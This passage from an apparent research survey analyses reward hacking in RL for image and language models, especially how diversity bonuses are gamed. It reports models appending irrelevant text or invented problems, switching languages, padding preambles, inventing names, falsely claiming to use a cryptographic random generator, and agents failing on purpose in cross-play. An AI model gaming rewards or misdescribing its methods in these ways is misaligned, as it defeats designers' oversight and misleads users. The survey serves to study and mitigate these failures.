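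The evidence for pessimism is better when the judges give graded scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used ensembles of five reward models and treated a much larger one as the true reward. They deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers by the ensemble's average score, true reward eventually fell. It did not fall when they used the lowest score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average. In reinforcement learning, these two rules still needed a KL penalty to prevent the decline, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance.

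Using the lowest score protects only if at least one reward model does not overrate the answer, as Coste and colleagues point out. It can also be too cautious. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues apply pessimism without an ensemble by training policies on a worst-case estimate of the true reward. These policies performed better in the worst case than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty.

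Some systems already apply pessimism to mathematical proofs, where accepting a false proof is worse than rejecting a sound one. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if all eight passes of its verifier find it correct. If the passes were independent and each had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, the system would accept a flawed proof only 0.4% of the time. But if each pass also wrongly rejected 5% of sound proofs, the system would reject about a third of all sound proofs. Another proof-writing system, MaxProof, uses the lowest of three judges' scores as its training reward. According to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, its developers adopted this rule after the model hacked an earlier reward that used a single judge.

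A designer can also combine the two approaches by training for variety and then choosing cautiously. For the second step, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique that normally rewards agents for exploring the unfamiliar, and uses it to make the choice among N answers more pessimistic. In a simplified model, this provably improves on picking the answer with the highest proxy reward. The combination would suit a policy trained with ROSA, whose sets contain both disputed and undisputed answers, but only if the cautious rule doesn't reject the unusual answers that the training was meant to preserve.

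## Diversity terms in training text and image models

Training for variety and then choosing cautiously works only if training preserves variety. Several recent methods for text and image generators therefore add a diversity term to reinforcement learning. These methods have worked well against strategy collapse, but there is much less evidence about reward hacking because only some of the studies measured it.

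### Held-out rewards as a test for hacking

No formula measures how good a picture is, so researchers can't compute an image generator's true reward. They check for reward hacking with held-out rewards, which are automatic scores that the model isn't trained on. If the trained reward rises while the held-out rewards fall, the model is probably increasing the trained reward in a way that makes the images worse.

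He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. For reinforcement learning, each step counts as an action, and the reward depends on the final image. In one task, the reward was how accurately the image showed the requested text. Training with GRPO and no KL penalty raised this accuracy from 0.58 to 0.93. Over the same run, the images' score on HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds.

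If held-out rewards are treated as the true reward, a model that scores below the base policy on them meets the formal definition of hacking. But held-out rewards are also proxies, and they can share a flaw with the trained reward, as happened with the ensembles of reward models. A model that has hardly changed will also show little or no drop in held-out scores, so a fair comparison needs methods that have reached about the same trained reward.

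### A penalty for suspicious images

GARDO starts from the observation that a KL penalty slows all learning, although only images with a misleading reward need it. It therefore penalises only images whose trained reward looks suspiciously high next to two auxiliary rewards, one for aesthetics and one, called ImageReward, for human preference:

uncertainty = share of the batch beaten on the trained reward − average share beaten on the auxiliary rewards.

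An image that scores higher than 90% of the batch on text accuracy, but higher than only 20% and 30% on the two auxiliary rewards, has an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty, and this share adjusts during training. The penalty misses exploits that raise all three rewards, and it may apply to an image that has better text and no other improvement, even though nothing is wrong with it.

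GARDO also resets the reference policy to the current one after at most 100 updates, or earlier if the divergence passes a threshold. Finally, it adds a diversity weight. The vision model DINOv3 turns each image into an embedding, and the image's weight is the cosine distance between its embedding and that of the most similar other image for the same prompt. If an image has a positive advantage (it scored above the group's average), GARDO multiplies the advantage by this weight. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that below-average images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

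He, Ye and colleagues also tested a much simpler change, removing GRPO's usual division of each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two images score 0.80 and 0.81, that division turns a trivial difference into advantages of −1 and +1. Removing it avoids amplifying such noise.

The table gives results for the text task after 600 training steps and for a second task after 2,000. In the second task, the reward depends on whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Diversity is the average distance between DINOv3 embeddings, apparently multiplied by 100.

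| Training | Objects: trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity | Text: trained reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty or division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| GRPO, KL penalty, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without diversity weight | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
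| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The selective penalty and the resets reduced hacking more than the diversity weight did. In the object task, GRPO without a penalty lowered HPSv3 by 2.97 points. GARDO without its diversity weight recovered 1.88 points at the same trained reward, and adding the weight recovered another 0.66. In the text task, the loss was 1.59 points. GARDO without the weight recovered 1.11, and adding the weight recovered another 0.53.

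GARDO did not eliminate hacking. In the object task, the HPSv3 score stayed below the base model's, and the score from PickScore, another model of human preference, stayed very slightly below. When He, Ye and colleagues continued training on the text task to 1,400 steps, the trained reward rose to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, and no held-out reward improved.

The ordinary KL penalty gave the best HPSv3 scores in both tasks, but a lower trained reward. Its coefficient was 0.01 for every image, while GARDO's was 0.04 for about a tenth of the images, an average of 0.004. The resets loosen GARDO's penalty further. Without a run that applied a similarly weak penalty to every image, it is hard to tell how much GARDO gained from choosing which images to penalise and how much from penalising less overall.

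The held-out scores are also not fully independent of training. He, Ye and colleagues count the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. PickScore, HPSv3 and ClipScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, are better evidence because GARDO doesn't use them.

### What the diversity weight added

The diversity weight clearly reduced collapse. In the object task, it raised diversity from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's level. Some improvement was expected, because GARDO computes the weight from the same DINOv3 embeddings used to measure diversity. In a toy problem with several clusters of high reward, training with the diversity weight alone also led the policy to a cluster that the base policy rarely visited.

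Its effect on hacking is less certain. At the same trained reward in the object task, PickScore rose from 22.10 to 22.34 and ClipScore from 28.6 to 29.4, in line with HPSv3. In the text task, PickScore and ClipScore did not change. The paper gives one figure per setting without error bars, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

The weight may also act as extra regularisation. As the formula stands, it mostly shrinks the advantages of varied images, although He, Ye and colleagues say that it amplifies them. The base model's images are on average about 0.22 apart, and an image's nearest neighbour is usually closer than that. Suppose two good images both have an advantage of 1, and their distances to the nearest image are 0.05 and 0.20. Their advantages become 0.05 and 0.20, while a bad image keeps its advantage of −1. The unusual image gets four times as much credit as the common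 one, but training reinforces good images far less than it suppresses bad ones.

That imbalance alone could preserve variety, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Zhu and colleagues that penalised only wrong answers. It could also limit hacking, because the model moves less strongly towards whatever scores well. A control run could multiply every positive advantage by a constant equal to the average diversity weight. If this control did as well on the held-out rewards as the diversity-weighted run, the reduction in hacking would have little to do with diversity. GARDO's ablation includes neither this control nor a run in which the image generator has the diversity weight but no KL penalty.

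Another experiment by He, Ye and colleagues shows that collapse can occur without hacking. They applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm, on the object task. The trained reward reached 0.95, and all five held-out rewards ended above the base model's scores, with HPSv3 at 12.17, so by the held-out test the model was not hacking. But its images became much more alike, with diversity falling by a third, from the base model's 21.8 to 14.6.

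### A diversity bonus for image generators

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) focus on collapse, which they argue would occur even with a well-designed reward. Their method, DRIFT, generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on the half that are most alike, which removes outliers. It also adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, and rewards each image for its average distance from the others in its group, with a cap to limit this reward for strange images.

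They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and, in separate runs, on HPSv2, another model of human preference. The table gives the results for the older version and PickScore, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Diversity is based on DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people.

| Training | Trained reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 |
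| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| GARDO | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 |

GRPO lost about half of the base model's diversity, and DRIFT lost about a quarter while earning much more reward. These losses were measured with DreamSim, which DRIFT's bonus also uses, but DRIFT did better than GRPO on three other measures of diversity. The KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well a stronger penalty would have preserved diversity.

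Liu, Li and colleagues compared training runs at similar levels of reward or diversity to measure what each part of DRIFT contributed. The diversity bonus alone improved diversity by 50% and reward by 55%. Selecting similar images improved diversity by 24% and reward by 46%, and the noise improved them by 9% and 11%. All three parts together improved diversity by 84% and reward by 127%. Much of DRIFT's advantage therefore comes from changes other than the diversity bonus.

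DRIFT's diversity bonus can favour a worse image for its variety, as other diversity bonuses can, although the paper offers a proof that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. The proof treats diversity as a potential, so each denoising step earns the change in diversity since the previous step. These changes add up to the diversity of the finished image, apart from a constant factor, so the model in effect gets an ordinary bonus. With a bonus weight of 0.5, an image with a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.6 scores 1.2, more than the 1.1 for an image with a reward of 1.0 and a diversity of 0.2. The usual theorem about potentials avoids this problem by requiring the potential to be zero at the end of an episode.

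None of this shows whether DRIFT reduces hacking, because Liu, Li and colleagues report no held-out reward. They could have scored the models trained on PickScore with HPSv2 and vice versa. The high trained reward of 0.92 could mean better images or more successful exploitation. The researchers warn that training on PickScore may make a model produce more sexual or otherwise unsafe images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, but they don't measure how often this happens.

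A larger test measured how far each trained model's images, taken as a whole, had moved from the base model's. On average, DRIFT's images were slightly farther away than the other trained models' for the older version of Stable Diffusion and somewhat closer for the newer one. This distance does not measure whether the images got better or worse.

### Preserving variety without rewarding it

A model can also keep more of its variety without a diversity reward. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) begins by training only five of the 20 denoising steps and gradually adds the rest. During training, it also splits each unfinished image into four branches, drops those that look unpromising and copies the good ones. In one ablation, training any five steps preserved more diversity than training all 20 did at a comparable reward. Restricting what training can change may therefore produce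 some of the variety that researchers attribute to diversity terms in other methods.

Neupane and colleagues compared iADD with DPOK, an earlier method that relies on a KL penalty. They report measuring diversity at a reward of 0.38 and reward at a diversity of 1.285.

| Method | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3565 | 1.3067 |
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 |
| iADD with KL penalty | 0.3800 | 1.3002 |

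These numbers don't quite fit that description. If DPOK had a diversity of 1.2855 at a reward of 0.38, its reward at a diversity of 1.285 should also be close to 0.38. The table more likely shows one point per method, with DPOK at the chosen diversity and iADD at the chosen reward. iADD still does better on both measures, but this version also includes a KL penalty, so the comparison suggests that iADD's changes work well alongside one. Neupane and colleagues say that iADD does even better without the penalty.

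The comparison is also weak evidence about reward hacking, because the reward and the diversity score both come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neupane and colleagues point out that CLIP may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken beside a chessboard for the prompt "chicken playing chess". A flaw like this could distort both the reward and the diversity score.

Neupane and colleagues' experiment with three-dimensional rooms is a better test. The model arranged furniture, and the reward depended only on whether a TV stand faced a bed at a suitable distance. Once each method had reached the same average reward, they measured how many objects overlapped (the collision rate), which the reward ignored. The untrained model's rate was 53.9%. This rose to 63.4% with DDPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for image generators, and to 64.1% with its extension B²-DiffuRL.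 With iADD it rose to 59.2%. iADD thus avoided nearly half of DDPO's increase, but its rooms still got worse in a way the reward didn't measure.

In a blind comparison of ordinary images, 40 people preferred iADD's to those of DDPO and B²-DiffuRL. Their judgement is closer to the true reward than another automatic score would be. But iADD took 7.4 hours of computing time to reach the reward that DDPO reached in 2.6, and the experiments don't isolate variety as the cause of the better ratings.

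### Answers that mean the same

A diversity term for text needs a way to tell a new answer from a reworded one. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. They trained it on 1,000 human-labelled pairs, and it agreed with people on 78% of 100 further pairs.

Their method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score from a reward model by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by two thirds. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full scores. A multiplied bonus of this kind can rank a varied but often wrong policy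 above a repetitive one that is always right.

Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 prompts from real users. DARLING adds a diversity term and also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the table separates the two changes for the smaller model. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the counts of distinct answers come from NoveltyBench, which tests how varied a model's answers are.

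| Training | General win rate | Creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Diversity reward, with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING prevented the collapse in diversity seen with GRPO, which cut the number of distinct answers by more than half. DARLING kept the number slightly above the untrained model's, and for the larger model, the number rose from 2.95 to 4.26. The classifier and NoveltyBench rely on the same human labels, which probably helps DARLING here. Sampling more randomly, a simpler way to add variety, still didn't let GRPO catch up. DARLING's answers were both better and more varied over a range of sampling temperatures.

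Diversity contributes less to the gain in quality. Leaving out the division accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point gain over GRPO in general win rate. In creative writing, it accounts for almost the whole gain, and the three improved versions are within each other's margins of error.

Li and colleagues did not measure whether their models exploited the quality reward. The win rates can serve as held-out scores, since GPT-4o took no part in training. But the win rates also rose sharply under ordinary GRPO, so by this test there was no hacking for the diversity reward to prevent.

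Some of the published examples suggest that reward hacking was worth checking for. In one, a user asks for one shop to try first for a leather wallet and says they don't need the whole thought process. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The DARLING version names Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but justifies each choice at length. When asked to pick a number, it sometimes claims to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model producing text on its own cannot do. The quality reward may favour such padding and invention. Li and colleagues show no GRPO answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell from the examples whether the diversity reward made this better or worse.

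The results in mathematics are easier to interpret, because a program checks the final answer and a wrong one gets no reward, however original it is. Li and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise when two solutions use the same strategy. On four sets of competition problems, a Qwen model with four billion parameters solved 26.9% on a single attempt with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% and 53.4% respectively. The variety therefore helped the model find correct answers it would otherwise have missed. But the reliable checker left little to exploit in the reward for correct answers, so these results are evidence about exploration and collapse rather than reward hacking.

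The only reward hacking that Li and colleagues report involved a diversity reward. In one ablation, they replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On the mathematics problems, the model learned to raise this count by switching languages or adding irrelevant remarks about the problem's difficulty. Its single-attempt accuracy still rose from 14.3% to 22.5%, but GRPO without any diversity reward did slightly better.

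## How agents game a diversity score

A diversity score is a proxy too. It measures one kind of difference between behaviours, which the designer hopes is the kind that matters, such as a new strategy or idea. An agent games the score if the measured difference rises while the difference that matters does not. The model that switched languages to produce unusual word sequences is an example, because translating a solution does not make it a new one.

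An agent can game a diversity score without lowering its task reward, so this can be harder to notice than ordinary reward hacking. Whether a change counts as gaming depends on what the outputs are for. Changing only the names may be enough for a teacher who wants ten versions of an arithmetic exercise, but not for someone who wants ten different short stories. In the known cases, agents exploit a flaw in the distance measure, a part of the output that the task reward ignores, or randomness in the environment.

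### Random text after a correct answer

The clearest case comes from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and added a bonus for variety among its answers to the same problem. The bonus depends on the matrix L of cosine similarities between the answers' embeddings. The determinant of L is the squared volume that these vectors span when each has length one, so it is close to zero if any two answers point in nearly the same direction. Answer i earns

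bonus = α × ln[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)],

where L₋ᵢ is the same matrix without answer i, and α sets the weight of the bonus. Adding the identity matrix I keeps the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity when two answers are alike.

When the task reward checked only the final result, the model learned to solve the problem and then write irrelevant text. In one problem, Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins, and the model had to find the total. It correctly answered 110, then wrote out a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it.

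Adding unrelated endings raises the bonus because correct solutions to one simple problem are otherwise very similar. If four answers all have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another, the formula gives each a bonus of about 0.27 at α = 1. If unrelated endings lower the similarity to 0.3, each earns about 0.64. The extra text doesn't reduce the task reward, because the checker doesn't read it. A model that is right 77% of the time, about the accuracy of the models in this study, gets all four answers right on at least 35% of problems. All four then earn the same task reward, and only the diversity bonus distinguishes them.

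Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the bonus by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would earn little. The model learned to append text that was only superficially related. In one answer, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it made up and solved another problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The similarity stayed high because the new problem shared a name and style with the prompt.

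In this example, the model marked 14 as the answer to the invented problem, using the format the prompt requested for the final answer. A checker that read the last marked answer would have rejected the response. But the model could then have learned to put the irrelevant text before the solution.

The hack disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the checker with a reward model that scores the whole response. The trained model then solved 76.3% of problems on the first attempt and 91.2% within ten attempts, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO without the bonus. The bonus can therefore produce useful variety if the reward covers the whole response. Chen and colleagues concede that needing a reward model limits their method, since many reasoning tasks are scored only on the final result.

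### Flaws in the distance measure

A model can also raise a diversity score because the formula is wrong. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained a Llama model to write ten different stories for the same prompt. Part of the reward was for variety in named entities, such as characters. For each name in a story, their original formula takes the share of the other nine stories that also contain it. It then averages these shares, subtracts the average from one and raises the result to the fifth power.

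Suppose a story has three names. The hero's name appears in all ten stories, and the other two names appear in none of the others. The average share is 1/3, so the story scores (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. If the model adds seven passers-by with unique names, the average falls to 1/10 and the score rises to 0.59, although all ten stories still use the same name for the hero.

With this formula, the trained model used more than twice as many names as the untrained one. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared three alternatives.

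| Name reward | Different names per ten stories | Names repeated between stories |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28 | 4.7 |
| Original formula | 62 | 2.8 |
| Original, with a penalty for an unusual number of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Shares summed instead of averaged | 21 | 2.1 |
| Original, with a cap on the number of names | 26 | 1.5 |

The original formula reduced repetition but also rewarded adding unnecessary names. The penalty only partly solved the problem. Summing the shares removes the incentive to add names but encourages leaving them out, since every shared name lowers the score. The cap worked best. If a story has more names than the untrained model typically uses, the formula divides by the typical number instead of the actual one, so extra names no longer dilute a repeated one. With a typical number of three, the story with seven passers-by would score 0.13 again.

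Average distance has a different flaw, because two tight clusters can maximise it. Suppose two of four answers have the same embedding and the other two share the exact opposite one. Their average cosine distance is 1.33, higher than the 1.0 for four unrelated answers with embeddings at right angles to one another. The determinant of L is 0 for the clusters and 1 for the unrelated answers, which is the intended order. Chen and colleagues tested both measures by training a model to recommend a city to visit and asking it 100 times.

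| Training | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| GRPO | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Bonus for average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Bonus based on the determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

Even with a better formula, the embeddings may not capture what matters. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos rewarded one version of their model for embedding distance instead of for variety in genre, tone, style and names. The average distance between stories rose from 0.174 to 0.230 during reinforcement learning. Variety in genre also improved, but variety in tone fell from 0.53 to 0.36 and variety in style from 0.55 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. If tone and style matter to the reader, much of the measured gain was spurious.

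Embeddings can also miss real differences between answers in reasoning tasks. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reward rare lines of reasoning by sorting the embeddings of answers into cells and counting how often each cell came up. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts gave little information about how the model had reasoned. An embedding score may therefore overlook a new method of proof but reward an unrelated paragraph at the end of an answer.

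### Randomness in the world

Some diversity rewards increase when an agent sees varied or surprising things. If the world contains a source of random events, the agent can collect this reward indefinitely without learning or doing anything new. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse an especially simple case and calculate which policies would maximise each reward. A particular training run may not find those policies.

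A machine has a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but keeps the display off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. Inspection mode is more informative because the agent can use the rule to simulate the display, but no finite period of silence shows that the alarm will never ring.

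Several common rewards favour the display:

- **Count bonus.** The agent earns 1/√n when it makes the same observation for the nth time. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that inspects earns about 63 in total, while one that keeps pressing the same play button earns about 104. For any period of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips inspection.
- **Surprise.** The reward is higher the less likely the agent thought the observation was. At startup, both modes produce two bits of surprise on average. After that, the running display adds one bit each time it changes, and the switched-off display adds none.
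- **Empowerment.** The agent earns more when its choice of actions has more influence on what it will observe. The buttons change the digit on the running display, so this reward also favours play mode.

Rewards designed for diverse behaviour can fail in similar ways. One is the entropy of the occupancy measure over states, which is highest when the agent spreads its time evenly. In a separate three-state world, every policy that maximises this entropy moves to an uninformative random state and stays there. Another method, Diversity Is All You Need, trains a set of skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they visit. In a five-state world, every optimal set of skills performs the one informative test at most half the time.

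A reward for changes in the agent's beliefs gives the display nothing, since digits from a known rule don't change any belief. But some formulas for this reward give more for learning less. Suppose the agent faces 16 equally likely possibilities, described by four unknown bits. It can learn all four bits at once, or learn only three, one at a time. If the reward is the total change in its probabilities, learning all four at once scores 1.875, while learning three separately scores 1 each, or 3 in total. Information gain, the reduction in uncertainty measured in bits, ranks the options correctly, with 4 for the first and 3 for the second.

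Viteri and colleagues prove that information gain rewards every real improvement in what the agent can find out, provided the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each a positive probability. They also construct a more general score, but no algorithm can calculate it accurately in every case. Even a perfect score of this kind would measure only what an agent learns, so it could still reward a hack that teaches the agent something.

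A language model can generate its own randomness. Suppose it writes 200 tokens of reasoning with an average surprise of 0.3, measured as the negative logarithm of each token's probability. If it then adds 200 random digits, each with a surprise of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the average rises to 1.3. The model can therefore game a reward for surprising text with the same trick as in the display example, without a random process in the outside world.

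### Capping the bonus

Dai and colleagues use exactly this kind of reward, and limit it because they expect the model to exploit it. If r is the task reward, the total reward is

r + ω × min(|r| / κ, α × average surprise),

where κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω is a weight that usually falls during training. With ω = 1 and κ = 2, a correct answer with a task reward of 1 can earn at most 1.5, and a wrong answer with a task reward of −1 can earn at most −0.5. However strange a wrong answer is, it therefore never scores above a correct one.

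When every answer in a group has the same task reward, the cap doesn't stop the bonus from determining which one GRPO reinforces. Only the bonuses differ, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into large advantages. In a group of wrong answers, GRPO therefore reinforces the strangest one unless every bonus reaches the cap. The same effect lets appended text raise an answer's advantage when all the answers are correct, even with a strict cap.

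On four sets of mathematics problems, Dai and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 50.6% by keeping the bonus strong early in training and then removing it abruptly. Average accuracy was 48.2% both with ordinary GRPO and with a constant bonus. However, removing the bonus doesn't necessarily undo what the model has learned from it. If a checker ignores irrelevant text, the model isn't penalised for continuing to write it once the bonus is gone.

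Chen and colleagues' bonus also has a limit, which is α × ln 5 ≈ 1.6α for four answers. When they multiplied the identity matrix by 0.1, which loosens this limit, the answers to general instructions became much more varied, but their average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. A limit keeps the bonus from overwhelming the task reward in this way, but it doesn't make the measured variety more meaningful.

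### Paying only for correct answers

A designer can also give the diversity bonus only to correct answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in DIVER, the method they present in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They also cap the bonus and reduce its weight over time. One of their two diversity scores compares the wording of answers to the same problem, and the other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other answers.

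Hu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems by comparing it with giving the bonus to all answers or only to wrong ones. In both alternatives, answers became extremely long and accuracy on test problems dropped sharply. They explain that a correct answer to a hard problem is difficult to find, while a longer and stranger answer is easy to write. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. The best version of DIVER averaged 43.1 on six sets of problems, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO without the bonus.

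These results also cast doubt on a proof that DIVER's bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. If that were true, the choice of which answers receive the bonus should matter much less. The proof has the same flaw as the one for the image method DRIFT.

Rewarding diversity only in correct answers would not have stopped the model that wrote about Bobby's dog, since its answer was correct. Irrelevant material can also raise the formula score. An answer whose four formulas all appear in other answers scores 0, but adding six irrelevant formulas that appear in none of them raises the score to 0.6. Hu and colleagues don't report this behaviour. When a language model ranked solutions from several methods for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, it put DIVER's first in 76.4% of cases, which suggests that they contained little padding. The cap and the falling weight may have discouraged it,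 or the harder problems may have produced fewer groups in which every answer was correct.

### Changing the measure or banning the trick

Nearest-neighbour distance, which GARDO also uses, prevents the model from raising its score by producing two tight clusters. If two answers are the same, both score zero, however far they are from the rest. But the model can still raise its score by giving each answer a different random ending, which moves it away from all the others, including its nearest neighbour.

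Learned equivalence tests, such as the classifier in DARLING, are better at ignoring changes in wording. But they don't solve the problem of appended text, because two correct answers with different invented problems attached do differ in meaning. The test would have to compare only the relevant part of each answer, such as the solution method. Training can also exploit the classifier's mistakes, as it can with any other learned reward.

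Fixed categories make a diversity score harder to inflate. In Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's final reward, a language model assigns each story one of nine genres, one of three tones and one of three styles. A story can't earn more by having extra genres, so the model writing the stories has to spread them over the categories. Three human evaluators rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5 for diversity and gave this method an average of 3.87. A method based on embedding distance averaged 2.95, although its stories were slightly farther apart by that measure. But fewer than 2% of that method's stories were complete, and their poor quality may have lowered its diversity rating. Categories also can't detect when two stories with different labels share a plot.

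Designers can also penalise particular tricks. *Forty Shades of Blue*, a 2026 paper on training a language model to give varied answers, uses penalties for excessive length, language switching and formatting errors.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports that without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model mixed languages to raise its diversity score. Penalties like these work against tricks the designer has already seen. They can also be hard to set, because a length limit that suits an essay is far too high for a question with a one-word answer.

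### What a quality threshold lets through

Many open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check, so designers pay the bonus only to answers that are good enough. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, a reward model first scores five answers from a frozen copy of the original model. The threshold for the same prompt is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score).

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. An answer can be worse than four of the five original ones and still exceed it. Six copies of the model then answer the question, each with a different role number in its prompt. Every answer above the threshold earns a bonus for its distance from its nearest neighbour.

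The threshold helps against crude gaming. Rewarding only diversity produced the most varied answers, but accuracy on general tests with role numbers collapsed. Simply adding the quality and diversity rewards together gave either little variety or lower accuracy, depending on the weight. With the threshold, the average distance between an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to open-ended questions rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and its accuracy on general tests without role numbers rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

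But the threshold is only as reliable as its reward model, and the one used here gives higher scores to wordy answers. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, it learned to begin its answers with needless preambles, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing the preambles raised the score only to 3.3. Chen and colleagues had used a smaller reward model from the same family to stop their model from appending text. A reward model that scores the whole answer catches what the checker misses, but it also introduces errors of its own.

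The bonus can even favour a hack that the reward model alone would rank below an honest answer. Suppose a question has one good, short answer, the threshold is 5, and the designer adds five times the distance to the quality score.

| Answer | Quality score | Distance to nearest neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, the same each time | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Padded answer, with a new preamble each time | 5.5 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
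| Random text | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The threshold excludes the random text, but the padded answer passes because any quality score above 5 is enough. It then overtakes the short answer because each new preamble earns the bonus again, and the short answer has no variants that could earn it.

The same applies to more serious hacks. If a flawed grader accepts a program that cheats, a diversity bonus rewards every version of the cheat that the distance measure treats as different, just as the evolved agents in the tomato garden reached the same bucket by different sequences of moves. To exclude these versions, the designer needs a quality test that the cheat fails, which the original reward lacked.

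## Sabotage when agents are rewarded for being incompatible

Text models can raise a diversity score by adding irrelevant endings or extra names because the score only compares what they write. Such surface changes shouldn't affect cross-play, a test used in cooperative games. In cross-play, agents that trained separately play together, and researchers treat a low joint score as a sign that they follow different strategies. Agents have also learned to game this test by failing on purpose.

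### Why train partners that don't fit together

Cooperation often depends on a convention, an arbitrary choice that works as long as everyone makes the same one. *Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers, who need to know which side of the road others use, but not exactly how they accelerate. Cooperative agents usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the copies often settle on a single convention and then do badly with independently trained partners.

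Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to build stacks worth up to 25 points. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) cites agents that scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves but only 0 to 5 with one another.

Researchers therefore train a set of partners with different conventions, from which a more adaptable agent can learn. Comparing the partners' actions is a poor way to find such a set, because it also counts trivial differences. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two teams in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. The teams divide the work in the same way but walk different routes, so their actions differ, but a cook from either team could easily join the other.

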